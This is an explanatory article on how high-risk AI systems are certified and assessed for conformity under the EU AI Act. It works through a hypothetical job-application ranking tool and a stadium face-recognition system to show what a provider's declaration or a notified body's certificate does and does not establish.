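# Certification and conformity assessment of high-risk AI: what a certificate shows and what it does not

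## What it means to certify something

Certification is a formal statement, by a body independent of both maker and user, that something meets stated requirements. It can apply to a machine, a medical device, a welder's skill or the way a company is run. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which covers every method of showing whether something meets the requirements that apply to it, including a maker's examination of its own product.

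The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, applies its strictest product requirements to "high-risk" AI systems. A system may be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment, or because of its role in a regulated product, such as a medical device. Anyone who markets such a system must first have its conformity with those requirements assessed. Outside the law, the word "certified" is used more loosely. Companies may use it when an auditor has approved their internal procedures, when a customer has cleared a system for use, or when they have merely published a document describing the system. The evidence differs in each case. People affected by a system mostly care how it behaves in use, and it is often unclear how much a finding about its design, paperwork or maker shows about that behavior.

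In an invented but ordinary case, a software company sells a tool that ranks job applications. It built version 3.2 on another company's language model, and a large employer uses the tool to decide which applications its recruiters read first. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) reproduces the Act's definitions. Under these, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and markets it under its own name, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority.

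### From selection to surveillance

Assessors in most industries share a vocabulary, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish as standard 17000. The current edition is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). The oldest terms come from the certification of traditional manufactured goods. In November 2001 ISO's committee on conformity assessment adopted a more general "functional approach", which describes the assessment of any object as a series of functions.

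An assessment needs an object and requirements for that object to meet. Together with a method, these form a scheme, the set of rules under which the assessment runs. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to designing schemes, says requirements can be as general as "safe to use" but recommends writing them as outcomes with limiting values and tolerances where possible. The difference matters a good deal for software that ranks people. A requirement could be "treats applicants fairly" or "places women and men in the top fifth at rates no more than two percentage points apart on a specified test set". Two competent assessors could reach opposite findings on the first without either making a mistake.

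The work starts with selection, which means planning the assessment and choosing what to examine. For the ranking tool, someone has to decide which version to examine and which occupations, languages and past applications to include. If the sample contains only English-language applications for office jobs, the assessor will learn little about warehouse applicants writing in Polish, however careful the later steps are.

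Next comes determination, the gathering of evidence. ISO/IEC distinguishes several activities here:

- Testing determines a characteristic of the object by a set procedure. A laboratory might run the same thousand applications twice, changing only the applicants' names, and count how many ranks move.
- Inspection is an examination that ends in a finding on conformity, and where the requirements are general the inspector relies on professional judgement.
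- An audit collects relevant information and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. Auditors often examine management systems, though they can audit products too.
- Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true.
- Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible.

The last two are easy to confuse. An assessor can verify the provider's claim that version 3.2 reached a certain accuracy on last year's applications. But the claim that version 3.2 will rank nurses well at a hospital that has never used it is about the future, so an assessor can confirm only that it is plausible.

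A reviewer then considers whether the selection and the evidence were suitable and adequate, and someone decides whether the object has been shown to fulfil the requirements. If they decide it has, the assessor may issue a statement saying so. This step is called attestation. The statement might be a certificate, a mark, a letter or an entry on a website.

Attestation involves an inference that readers of certificates tend to miss. According to ISO/IEC's draft guide, test results apply only to the items tested, whereas the statement of conformity can cover the entire object. For kettles, the inference is from a few samples to the rest of the production line, which is reasonable if the factory keeps using the same parts and methods. Copies of a software version are identical, so differences between them are mostly not a concern. For the ranking tool, the risky inference is from the applications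 in the test to those it will receive later, and a controlled production line does nothing to support that inference.

Some schemes add surveillance, which means repeating assessment activities to keep the statement valid. The draft guide recommends deciding whether it is needed by considering whether the object can change significantly over time, whether production continues, and whether the maker keeps using a mark. In one type of product scheme, the certifier examines samples and certifies the type, but does no surveillance. Its attestation does not cover items made afterwards, although it may let the manufacturer cite the certificate when declaring that those items conform. In other schemes, the certifier takes new samples from shops or the factory, or audits the maker's management at intervals. For the ranking tool, surveillance might mean checking a sample of live rankings every few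 months. The issuer of a statement can suspend or withdraw it, but without surveillance may not learn that it should.

### Who does the assessing

A first-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the object being assessed, or that is itself the object. If the software company pays a consultant to audit its tool on its behalf and under its control, the audit is still first-party.

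Second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the object. The employer is the obvious candidate, and ISO/IEC also counts consumer organisations and regulators acting for the public as representatives of users' interests. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Independence in this sense means freedom from another's control or authority, which is compatible with taking the provider's money. Scholars have criticised the AI Act on just this ground, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, report: it entrusts assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. (Jacobs and the other contributors work for Germany's national accreditation body, so they write from inside the system.)

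An attestation is called a declaration when a first party makes it and a certification when a third party does. The standard has no separate name for second-party attestation. These names do not indicate how demanding the requirements were. Drafting rules that ANSI, the American standards institute, reproduces in its training material require standards writers to follow a "neutrality principle", so that a maker, a buyer or an independent body could each assess conformity with the same text. A declaration and a certificate may therefore rest on identical requirements and similar tests, but the certificate adds the judgement of another party with less to gain from a favourable answer.

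Accreditation is an accreditation body's third-party attestation that a certification body or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. If an accredited body certifies the ranking tool, the accreditation is a reason to trust that body's methods, but the accreditor has not assessed the tool. A laboratory's test report is not a certificate either, because a laboratory can report measurements without anyone deciding whether they are good enough. Registration is the entry of a name in a list, though some certifiers also use the word for management-system certificates. A listing can count as an attestation if it is based on an assessor's decision. Otherwise it shows only that somebody supplied the details.

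The phrase "ISO certified" muddles these roles. ISO writes standards and, as its own page *Conformity assessment* makes clear, leaves certification to external bodies.

### The blanks in a certificate

To interpret a certificate, a reader needs to know who attests, about which object and version, against which requirement, on what evidence, from what date, and for which use. "Our hiring AI is certified" provides almost none of this information. ISO/IEC's draft guide calls for a certificate that unambiguously identifies its object, so a product name without a version number would be inadequate. The guide also calls for scheme rules on how far the object may change before someone must assess it again.

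The object deserves the most attention, because one product name can cover an organisation, a process, a design, a particular version and an installed system. For the ranking tool, the organisation is the software company, and the process is how its engineers train, test and release new versions. The design fixes the tool's components, their connections and any built-in constraints. Version 3.2 implements that design with particular settings and a particular language model. The installed system combines this version with the employer's job descriptions, cut-off score and recruiters, who may or may not read past the first page of results.

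An accurate certificate for one of these can leave a reader with no information about the others. If the software company's written procedures never require a comparison of older and younger applicants, the company can follow them exactly, pass an audit of its compliance with them, and still sell a tool that pushes older applicants down the list. The draft guide separates management systems from products in principle. Where a scheme covers both, each has its own requirements, which do not apply to the other. Its example is a company that has a certified environmental management system and separately declares how much recycled material a product contains, which nobody could work out from the certificate.

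A supplier's certificate for its language model does not cover the ranking tool built on that model, because the tool's maker has added instructions, scoring rules and a separate purpose. If the supplier changes the model while the tool is still labelled version 3.2, the version number no longer identifies what is being certified.

The table fills in the blanks for five claims that someone might make about the tool. The second claim refers to a notified body, which is an assessment body that an EU member state has designated and notified to the European Commission. The column for that claim shows what a notified body's certificate would contain if the AI Act provided for one. It is hypothetical because, as Jacobs and colleagues explain, the Act leaves the assessment of recruitment tools to the provider's internal control, without a notified body.

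| | Declaration of conformity | Notified-body certificate (hypothetical) | Management-system certificate | Approval to deploy | Documentation release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Provider (first party) | Notified body (third party) | Certification body (third party) | Employer (second party) | Provider; no attestation |
| Object | Version 3.2 | Version 3.2, through its technical documentation | The provider's organisation and procedures | Version 3.2 as installed at the employer | Whatever version the text describes |
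| Requirement | AI Act rules for high-risk systems | The same rules | A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | The employer's own conditions | None needed |
| Evidence | Provider's internal checks and technical file | Review of that file and of the quality management system | Audit of procedures and records | Provider's papers and a local trial | Results the provider chose to publish |
| Date | Signature, before release | Issue to expiry | Issue to expiry, with repeat audits | Approval until the next review | Publication |
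| Use | The purpose the provider states | The same purpose | No particular use of the tool | Ranking for named posts, with a recruiter's check | Uses the text mentions |

All five claims could be genuine at their own level without answering an applicant's question. The approval to deploy is closest to the tool's behaviour in use because it covers the employer's own setting, but its value depends on how thorough the local trial was. The management-system certificate comes from an independent auditor but is furthest from any individual ranking. A claim's independence is therefore separate from how closely it relates to the tool's behaviour.

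### Makers assess, authorities police

The AI Act borrows many of its mechanisms from EU product law, particularly the New Legislative Framework of 2008. One part of that framework, Regulation 765/2008, provides for private assessment bodies supervised by a single public accreditation body in each country. The other, Decision 768/2008, is a template for product laws that offers eight assessment procedures, called modules A to H. Lawmakers choose among them based on how much outside involvement a product seems to need.

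Under the EU product rules that require CE marking, the manufacturer carries the main responsibility. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The 2022 Blue Guide*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's official guidance, describes how the manufacturer prepares the technical documentation, draws up the EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. By affixing the marking, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the applicable EU requirements. The marking is not a quality award or a licence granted by an authority. The law also requires a notified body to be involved for some riskier products, but many goods go on sale without anyone outside the manufacturer having examined the technical documentation.

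Public authorities mostly get involved after conformity assessment, under a separate law. According to CMS's *EU product rules overhaul*, the New Legislative Framework governs CE marking and conformity assessment, while the Market Surveillance Regulation governs enforcement for non-food products. Authorities can reach only a fraction of what is on sale. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that, in a coordinated check, authorities examined nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces. More than four in ten lacked required details, such as the name of a responsible person in the EU. The check covered the information in listings, so it does not measure how many products were dangerous. It does show that sellers often neglect even duties that anyone can check online, and a provider's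 internal test records are much harder to see.

Lawmakers had a practical reason to put AI into this framework. Many AI systems are built into machines or medical devices that already undergo assessment, and a common template spares their makers a second procedure. The framework suits a system like the ranking tool less well. A badly wired kettle is dangerous in any kitchen, but the harm from a ranking tool depends heavily on who applies and what the employer does with the list.

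The Commission is reviewing the New Legislative Framework, standardisation and market surveillance together under the name "European product act", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In March, the European Commission (2026) expected to adopt a proposal to revise the framework in the third quarter of the year. New modules would not bind AI providers immediately. Jacobs and colleagues note that legislators would first have to write them into the individual product laws and could change them again in the process.

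## How the EU AI Act has high-risk systems assessed

The AI Act has two assessment procedures of its own, one in which the provider checks its own system and one in which a notified body examines the provider's work. For AI inside products that EU law already regulates, the Act mostly uses the product's existing procedure. Which procedure applies depends largely on the legal ground that makes a system high-risk, and much less on how the system works or how badly it could fail.

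*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended parts of these rules before providers had to follow them. It moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of a regulated product. Legislators cited late European standards and member states' delays in setting up authorities and assessment arrangements. As of December 2026, no provider has had to complete one of these assessments, so arguments about how well they work rest on the legal text and on experience with other products.

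### Two ways to become high-risk

The ranking tool is high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated version of the Act, lists four grounds for exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The software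 company's tool does not qualify, even if it only prepares applications for recruiters, because the exemption never covers profiling, which includes the automated evaluation of a person's likely performance at work.

A tool that only converts CVs into a common format would have a better claim to exemption from the high-risk requirements. Its provider would decide this itself, write down the reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the reasons, but nobody has to approve them beforehand. Self-assessment under the Act therefore starts with whether the requirements apply.

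An AI system can also be high-risk because of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Article 6(1) sets two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of one, and the law must require a third-party assessment before the product is sold. Software that interprets medical scans can meet both conditions.

The 2026 amendments narrowed this group. A safety component is now one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. A product also does not qualify if it needs an outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as its use of the radio spectrum.

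Products in Section A of Annex I, which include toys, lifts and medical devices, must meet the AI Act's requirements as part of their own assessment. For products in Section B, such as vehicles, the Act leaves nearly everything to sector law. The amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B. An industrial robot with an AI safety function will therefore be assessed under machinery law alone, and the Commission must add AI requirements to that law in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council require "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act, so the effect of the move depends on how the Commission drafts those requirements.

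### What the system has to meet

A conformity assessment under the Act asks whether a system meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15:

- **Article 9, risk management.** The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It tests the system against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance.
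- **Article 10, data.** Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- **Article 11, technical documentation.** The provider writes a file that demonstrates compliance and keeps it up to date.
- **Article 12, record-keeping.** The system must be able to log events automatically.
- **Article 13, information for deployers.** Instructions for use state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the known limitations.
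- **Article 14, human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's output, disregard it, and stop the system.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The system must reach an "appropriate" level of each and keep to it throughout its life.

None of these articles sets a pass mark. If the software company tolerates a gap of two percentage points between the rates at which women and men reach the top fifth of the list, it can defend that gap as appropriate to the tool's purpose, and it could try to defend a gap of five points in the same way.

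*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of Articles 9 to 15 concerns the technology itself. The team, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, split the articles as they stood before the amendments into 87 requirements, and four raters sorted them. They found that 27 address a source of risk specific to AI, such as biased data or people's tendency to over-trust a machine. Another 40 prescribe a process, and 20 call for a document. All 18 requirements in Article 9 prescribe a process.

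The count is rough, because the raters were all AI specialists from one institution and agreed least about which requirements were specific to AI. It also understates the effect of Article 9, since a provider that follows the prescribed process properly will find and reduce real risks. Even so, a favourable finding under these articles is largely about how the provider worked and what it wrote down. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the AI-specific requirements do not explicitly address distribution shift, where the inputs a system receives in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. Distribution shift is one of the more likely causes of failure when a hiring tool moves from office jobs to warehouse jobs. The general duty to manage foreseeable risks still covers it, but the provider has to identify the risk itself.

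### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 assigns the procedures. The table shows the main cases under the amended text.

| Ground for being high-risk | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Internal control under Annex VI | None |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | None under Annex VI; a notified body under Annex VII |
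| Biometrics in all other cases | Annex VII | Notified body |
| Products in Annex I, Section A | The product's own procedure, with AI requirements added | Depends on the product law |
| Products in Annex I, Section B, such as machinery and vehicles | The sector's own law | Depends on that law |

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only listed uses for which the Act can require an outside assessor. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt if suitable standards are not available. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published by then, and the others were still in development.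 Unless more are published before December 2027, a company selling face recognition will need a notified body to review its quality management system and technical documentation.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has been responsible for the outside assessment of certain systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they are built on, though the Commission must have notified bodies do the work.

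### The ranking tool under internal control

Recruitment is in point 4 of Annex III, so the software company follows Annex VI. It begins with its quality management system, the documented procedures it uses to control its work. Article 17 lists thirteen aspects that these procedures must cover, including design control, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may handle some of these aspects in a simplified way.

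The company then examines its technical documentation to decide whether version 3.2 meets Articles 9 to 15. Its engineers might ask whether the test data include enough warehouse applicants writing in Polish, whether the tool reaches the accuracy threshold they set, and whether a recruiter can tell why an applicant ranks low and move that person up. Finally, the company verifies that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

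Suppose the engineers find only forty applications in Polish in the test data. They could collect more, or they could restrict the intended purpose to applications in English and German and state the restriction in the instructions for use. The assessment measures the tool against the purpose the provider defines, so the narrower purpose could make a favourable finding easier to reach. The restriction would do little to protect someone who applied in Polish to an employer that ignored the instructions, although the provider must also consider misuse that it can reasonably foresee.

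When the company is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity. In it, the company identifies the system, states that it meets the requirements, and takes responsibility for compliance. The company must keep the declaration for ten years and give authorities a copy if they ask. It does not have to send the technical documentation to anyone before the sale.

The company also affixes the CE marking. For software that customers reach online, the marking is digital, and customers must be able to find it easily through the interface or a machine-readable code. Before the tool goes on sale, the company registers itself and the tool in the EU database. A public authority that deploys the tool must also register its use. A private employer does not have to, so an applicant may find the tool in the database without learning which private companies use it.

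Nobody outside the company has approved the tool or issued a certificate for it. Under the Act, notified bodies issue certificates using the Annex VII procedure, which Article 43 does not make available for recruitment tools. The Act therefore provides no certificate for such a tool, even if a website advertises it as "certified under the EU AI Act". The company may pay for a private audit, but even a good one cannot replace the internal control. Customers can check the CE marking, which is followed by a notified body's identification number if one was responsible for the assessment. The ranking tool's marking has no number.

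The company may not have to do any of this for version 3.2. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way, as long as the design stays the same. If the first employer receives version 3.2 in November 2027, the company can keep selling it to new customers without an assessment. For some years, two employers could therefore lawfully use similar ranking tools, only one of which has been assessed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

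### AI inside regulated products

A manufacturer of scan-reading software follows the procedure in medical device law, but the assessment must also cover Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer keeps one technical file and signs one declaration for all the EU laws involved. This saves work, but most of the product procedures are older than the AI Act and were not written with AI in mind.

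Jacobs and colleagues mapped every procedure in the Section A laws onto the products that can use it. One problem they found is in how the AI Act determines which products are high-risk. Article 6(1) depends on whether product law requires a third-party assessment, so any exception in product law carries over into the AI Act. The clearest example is medical devices custom-made for a particular patient. Software of this kind could inform a decision that might kill the patient, and medical device law would place it in the highest risk class. Yet that law does not require a third-party assessment unless the device is an implant. Without that requirement, the AI in the device is not high-risk under Article 6(1), and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply.

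Medical device law has other safeguards for these products, and perhaps few AI systems fit the description. But the flaw in the rule is more general, because whether anyone examines the AI depends on the product's category, and adding AI can make a product riskier than products in that category are assumed to be. The 2026 amendments did not add a fallback for such cases.

The amendments did help with a related uncertainty, which is whether AI in a product counts as high-risk when the manufacturer can avoid third-party assessment. Current toy rules, for instance, let a manufacturer do this by applying harmonised standards. Read literally, Article 6(1) might treat AI in such a toy as not high-risk, because no outside assessment is strictly required. Jacobs and colleagues argued that it is high-risk, because Article 43(3) lets makers of high-risk products use this option only if they also apply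 standards covering the AI requirements. That condition would be pointless if their products were never high-risk. The amended text fits this reading, since it confirms that a manufacturer keeps the standards-based option even when its product contains a high-risk AI system.

The other problem is that many product assessment procedures examine a sample or a design without auditing the manufacturer's quality management system. That may be enough for a pressure valve, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that it is inconclusive for an AI system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, because a single examination cannot predict all its later behaviour. Much then depends on how the manufacturer responds to unexpected behaviour, and only repeated checks can show whether it follows its own procedures.

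The original Article 43(3) added some checks of the AI system's technical documentation to the product procedures, but no assessment of the quality management system. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the amending law added that assessment but deleted the sentence on documentation checks. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, under the proposal, an assessor could have approved the organisation without examining the AI system where a product procedure relied on quality assurance alone.

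The European Parliament and Council did not adopt that version. Under their final text, an assessment of the quality management system "shall also be undertaken", and specified parts of Annex VII apply. These include points 3 and 5, on assessing the quality management system and its continued surveillance. Points 4.3 to 4.5 and a paragraph of point 4.6 also apply, and they cover the technical documentation and possible tests of the AI system. The law was signed on 8 July 2026, so it had already dealt with the problem when the warning was published on 17 July.

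The parts of Annex VII that now apply assign tasks to a notified body, but the same article still lets manufacturers avoid a third party by applying standards. The text does not specify who carries out those tasks when a manufacturer does so. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that particular AI Act requirements can be limited.

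### The dispute over self-assessment

For most listed uses, only the company that wants to sell the system assesses it before sale. One argument for this is that the company knows where its training data came from and which applicants its tool handles badly, while an outsider learns mainly what the technical documentation discloses.

Certifiers' capacity is a more pressing concern. When legislators passed the Act in 2024, they limited the role of third parties, at least for an initial phase, citing the experience of existing certifiers and the different nature of the risks. A body that has spent decades testing electrical equipment may know little about discrimination in hiring. The 2026 amendments include codes for the kinds of AI system that a notified body can be designated to assess. For the uses in Annex III, there are codes for three kinds of biometric system and none for recruitment.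 If the law required outside assessment of every Annex III system tomorrow, the likely results would be long queues or hasty certificates, which could do harm if employers took them as a reason to skip their own trials.

Self-declaration also makes clear who is responsible. The company signs the declaration and faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if it breaks its obligations as a provider.

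Critics worry more about the provider's incentives than about its knowledge. The company defines the purpose, chooses the test data and thresholds, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and can sell the product only if it concludes that the system complies. Precise requirements would limit this problem, because an authority could later repeat the measurement and show that the conclusion was wrong. It is much harder to prove that a company misjudged what was "appropriate" or "sufficiently representative". Where standards are absent, the Act requires outside assessment of biometric systems but still lets providers of recruitment systems assess their own.

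Self-declaration also relies on authorities finding mistakes after sale, which works best when failures are visible. The owner of a kettle that gives electric shocks will complain, but an applicant whom the tool ranks nine-hundredth will probably receive a rejection and never suspect the software. Internal control does little to make up for the missing complaints. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI requires only a one-time check of the quality management system and the monitoring arrangements, with no equivalent of the surveillance in Annex VII. If the company stops monitoring its tool after six months, no assessor is due to visit and notice.

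Critics of self-assessment are right about incentives, but a notified body might not catch what the company missed. The provider would be its paying customer, and it would read much the same documentation and interpret the same vague terms. The critics' strongest point is about surveillance, because regular outside visits would add evidence that nobody now collects. The capacity argument supports self-assessment only while capacity is short.

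Article 43(6) empowers the Commission to extend all or part of Annex VII to the other listed uses, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the resources. The Commission could, in principle, require surveillance audits of recruitment tools without requiring an outside assessment before sale. Once providers have completed their self-assessments, independent assessors could test how well internal control works by re-examining a sample of the systems and counting how often they reach a different finding.

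### What the provider gains in law

A completed assessment, together with the declaration, marking and registration, lets the company sell version 3.2 throughout the EU, but it does not settle whether the tool complies. A national authority can require the company to demonstrate conformity, and can order corrections or take the tool off the market if the company fails to do so. Equality bodies can obtain the documentation they need through the market surveillance authority, which may be the most realistic way for an applicant who suspects a problem to get someone to look at the tool.

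Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to remove that risk. Legislators evidently allowed for the possibility that a system could pass its assessment and still behave unacceptably in use.

Jacobs and colleagues emphasise that the CE marking does not protect a company from compensation claims either. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts take safety requirements into account, so compliance can count in the manufacturer's favour, but it is not a general defence. Compliance exempts the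 manufacturer from liability only if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect.

Non-compliance has a stronger effect than compliance. If an injured person shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the manufacturer must rebut this. A patient whose tumour the scan-reading software missed could therefore use gaps in the manufacturer's assessment as evidence, but the manufacturer could not end the case by producing its declaration or a notified body's certificate.

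The rejected job applicant would get little from this directive. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of certain data, so discrimination or a lost job is not by itself grounds for a claim. The applicant would normally have to sue the employer under equality law. The court would need to know how the tool and the recruiters treated that applicant and others who applied for the same job. The software company's declaration could not show this, because the company signed it before any of them had applied.

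## Notified bodies and the certificates they issue

The maker of the ranking tool will never deal with a notified body, but a maker of face recognition probably will. Suppose a company wants to sell a system to a football stadium. Cameras at the gates would compare each visitor's face with photographs of people the club has banned, and a steward would stop anyone the system flags. Data protection law may forbid this. If the use is lawful, the AI Act treats the system as remote biometric identification, and while the harmonised standards are incomplete, the company needs a notified body's certificate before selling the system.

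### How an organisation becomes a notified body

Many notified bodies are private testing and certification companies. An organisation that wants to become a notified body under the AI Act applies to the notifying authority in its own country, which checks its independence, competence, staffing and security. If the organisation passes, the authority designates it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. Only bodies that have gone through this procedure may act as notified bodies under the Act, according to *Notification*, a page from the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. Germany intends to rely on the authorities that already notify assessors of medical devices, radio equipment and other products.

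According to Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024), a copy of the Act's original text, a notification must give full details of the body's assessment activities, the procedures it may use, the types of AI system it may assess and the proof of its competence. Accreditation is the preferred proof, although a body can offer other documents. Including an accreditation certificate also shortens the time the Commission and other member states have to object, from two months to two weeks.

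Accreditors use different standards for different kinds of bodies. EN ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services. These bodies must evaluate the product itself, and someone who took no part in the evaluation must review the results and make the certification decision. EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that certify management systems, whose auditors sample records and interview staff to check whether a company controls its work properly. EN ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies.

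Neither the EU nor the member states have set a standard for bodies that use Annex VII, the Act's own procedure for outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues report that European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, recommends ISO/IEC 17065, but the recommendation is not binding. The association recommends this standard because Annex VII includes an examination of technical documentation, which belongs to product certification, as well as an audit of the quality management system.

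For some products with their own assessment procedures, such as certain boats and radio equipment, manufacturers can choose a procedure based on full quality assurance. For this procedure, the association often recommends 17021-1, with parts of 17020 added so that auditors know enough about the product to make professional judgements. Product knowledge is important for AI because an auditor trained only in management systems could notice that a company has no procedure for testing face recognition on darker skin, but might not notice when a test is too small to reveal a problem.

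An accredited organisation becomes a notified body only after a member state designates and notifies it. In March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a large testing company, announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. DEKRA called itself the first certification body with such an accreditation and said it was "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" of these systems. It would still need to be designated and notified before it could issue certificates under Annex VII. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish a list of notified bodies, with their identification numbers and the activities each may carry out, so customers can check an organisation's status.

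### What a body's codes mean

Annex XIV lists the codes that define the scope of a notified body's designation. The European Parliament and Council wanted each body to be competent to assess the systems it receives, so the codes describe both a system's use and its technology.

| Group | What the codes identify | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIP, 11 codes | The EU law that covers the product | AIP 0111, medical devices |
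| AIB, 3 codes | The kind of biometric system | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification |
| AIH, 8 codes | The underlying technology | AIH 0204, image and video; AIH 0301, generative AI; AIH 0401, emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

A body that assesses the stadium system would need AIB 0201 for the use and AIH 0204 for the technology. If the company added an AI agent that decides by itself which cameras to search and whom to report, AIH 0401 might also be relevant.

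A technology code records an authority's view of the notified body, not of the AI systems it assesses. A body can hold the code for agentic AI even if it has refused a certificate to every agent it has examined. The code also does not create an approval route for agents. The provider of an agent that ranks job applicants still assesses it internally, because the agent is used for recruitment.

AIH 0401 is also the hardest code to award with confidence. It covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes", so an authority has to judge whether a body is competent in technologies that may have little in common, some of which do not exist yet. It is unclear whether an agent built on a language model belongs under this code, the one for generative AI, or both. A customer who sees AIH 0401 in the Commission's list should therefore ask which agents the body's staff have tested.

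### A face recognition system under Annex VII

The company applies to a notified body of its choice. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the company to submit the documentation of its quality management system, a list of the AI systems covered by that management system, and the technical documentation for each. The company must also declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. Notified bodies have to inform each other of refusals, which makes it harder for a company to try one after another until it finds a lenient one.

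The notified body first decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17. Its auditors might ask who approves a new release, how the engineers obtained their photographs of faces, and what happens when a club reports that a steward stopped the wrong person. The body then examines the technical documentation for the stadium system.

Suppose the company reports in its documentation that the system wrongly flags one visitor in a thousand and catches nine banned people out of ten. On a match day with 50,000 visitors, 20 of them banned, the stewards would receive about 50 false alarms and 18 correct ones. Nearly three-quarters of the people they stopped would have done nothing wrong. The assessor has to decide whether this accuracy is "appropriate" for a stadium, and whether a steward with a queue at the gate can realistically check each alarm.

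Where relevant, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data it needs for its work. It might find that the company took nearly all its test photographs in daylight, although most matches are in the evening. The body can then require more evidence or further tests. If the company's tests still do not satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

Testing a system independently takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the system wrongly flags no more than about one visitor in a thousand, a tester needs roughly 3,000 people who are not on the banned list, and the system must not flag any of them. Showing the same for older women, or for men with dark skin, takes roughly 3,000 people from each group. A notified body is unlikely to have photographs of that many people, and if it borrows the company's, its test is no longer fully independent. Team-NB's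 *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of notified bodies for medical devices, identifies the supply of independent, well-documented data and lawful, secure access to the manufacturer's own data as the two critical data challenges.

The notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary to assess conformity, if it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and if it makes a reasoned request. The rules on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. Most assessors will therefore study what the system does with test inputs without looking inside it. This is mostly good enough for measuring error rates at a stadium gate, but it is weaker for finding rare failures. For example, if a certain pattern on a scarf stops the system from recognising anyone who wears it, a tester would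 have to think of trying that pattern to discover the problem.

Two notified bodies could follow all these steps and still demand different amounts of evidence. A draft European standard, prEN 18285, is meant to make their assessments more consistent, according to VDE, a German technology association. The standard would set out the phases of an assessment, the types of evidence needed for each requirement, and the responsibilities of the provider and the assessor.

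### The certificate

If the stadium system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The name is accurate, because the body has mainly assessed documentation, with as much testing as it thought necessary. The certificate must give the provider's name and address, the conclusions of the examination, any conditions on its validity, and the data needed to identify the system. The certificate and its annexes must also contain the information needed to evaluate the system's conformity and, where applicable, to control the system in use. The company uploads a copy to the EU database, where a football fan could look it up.

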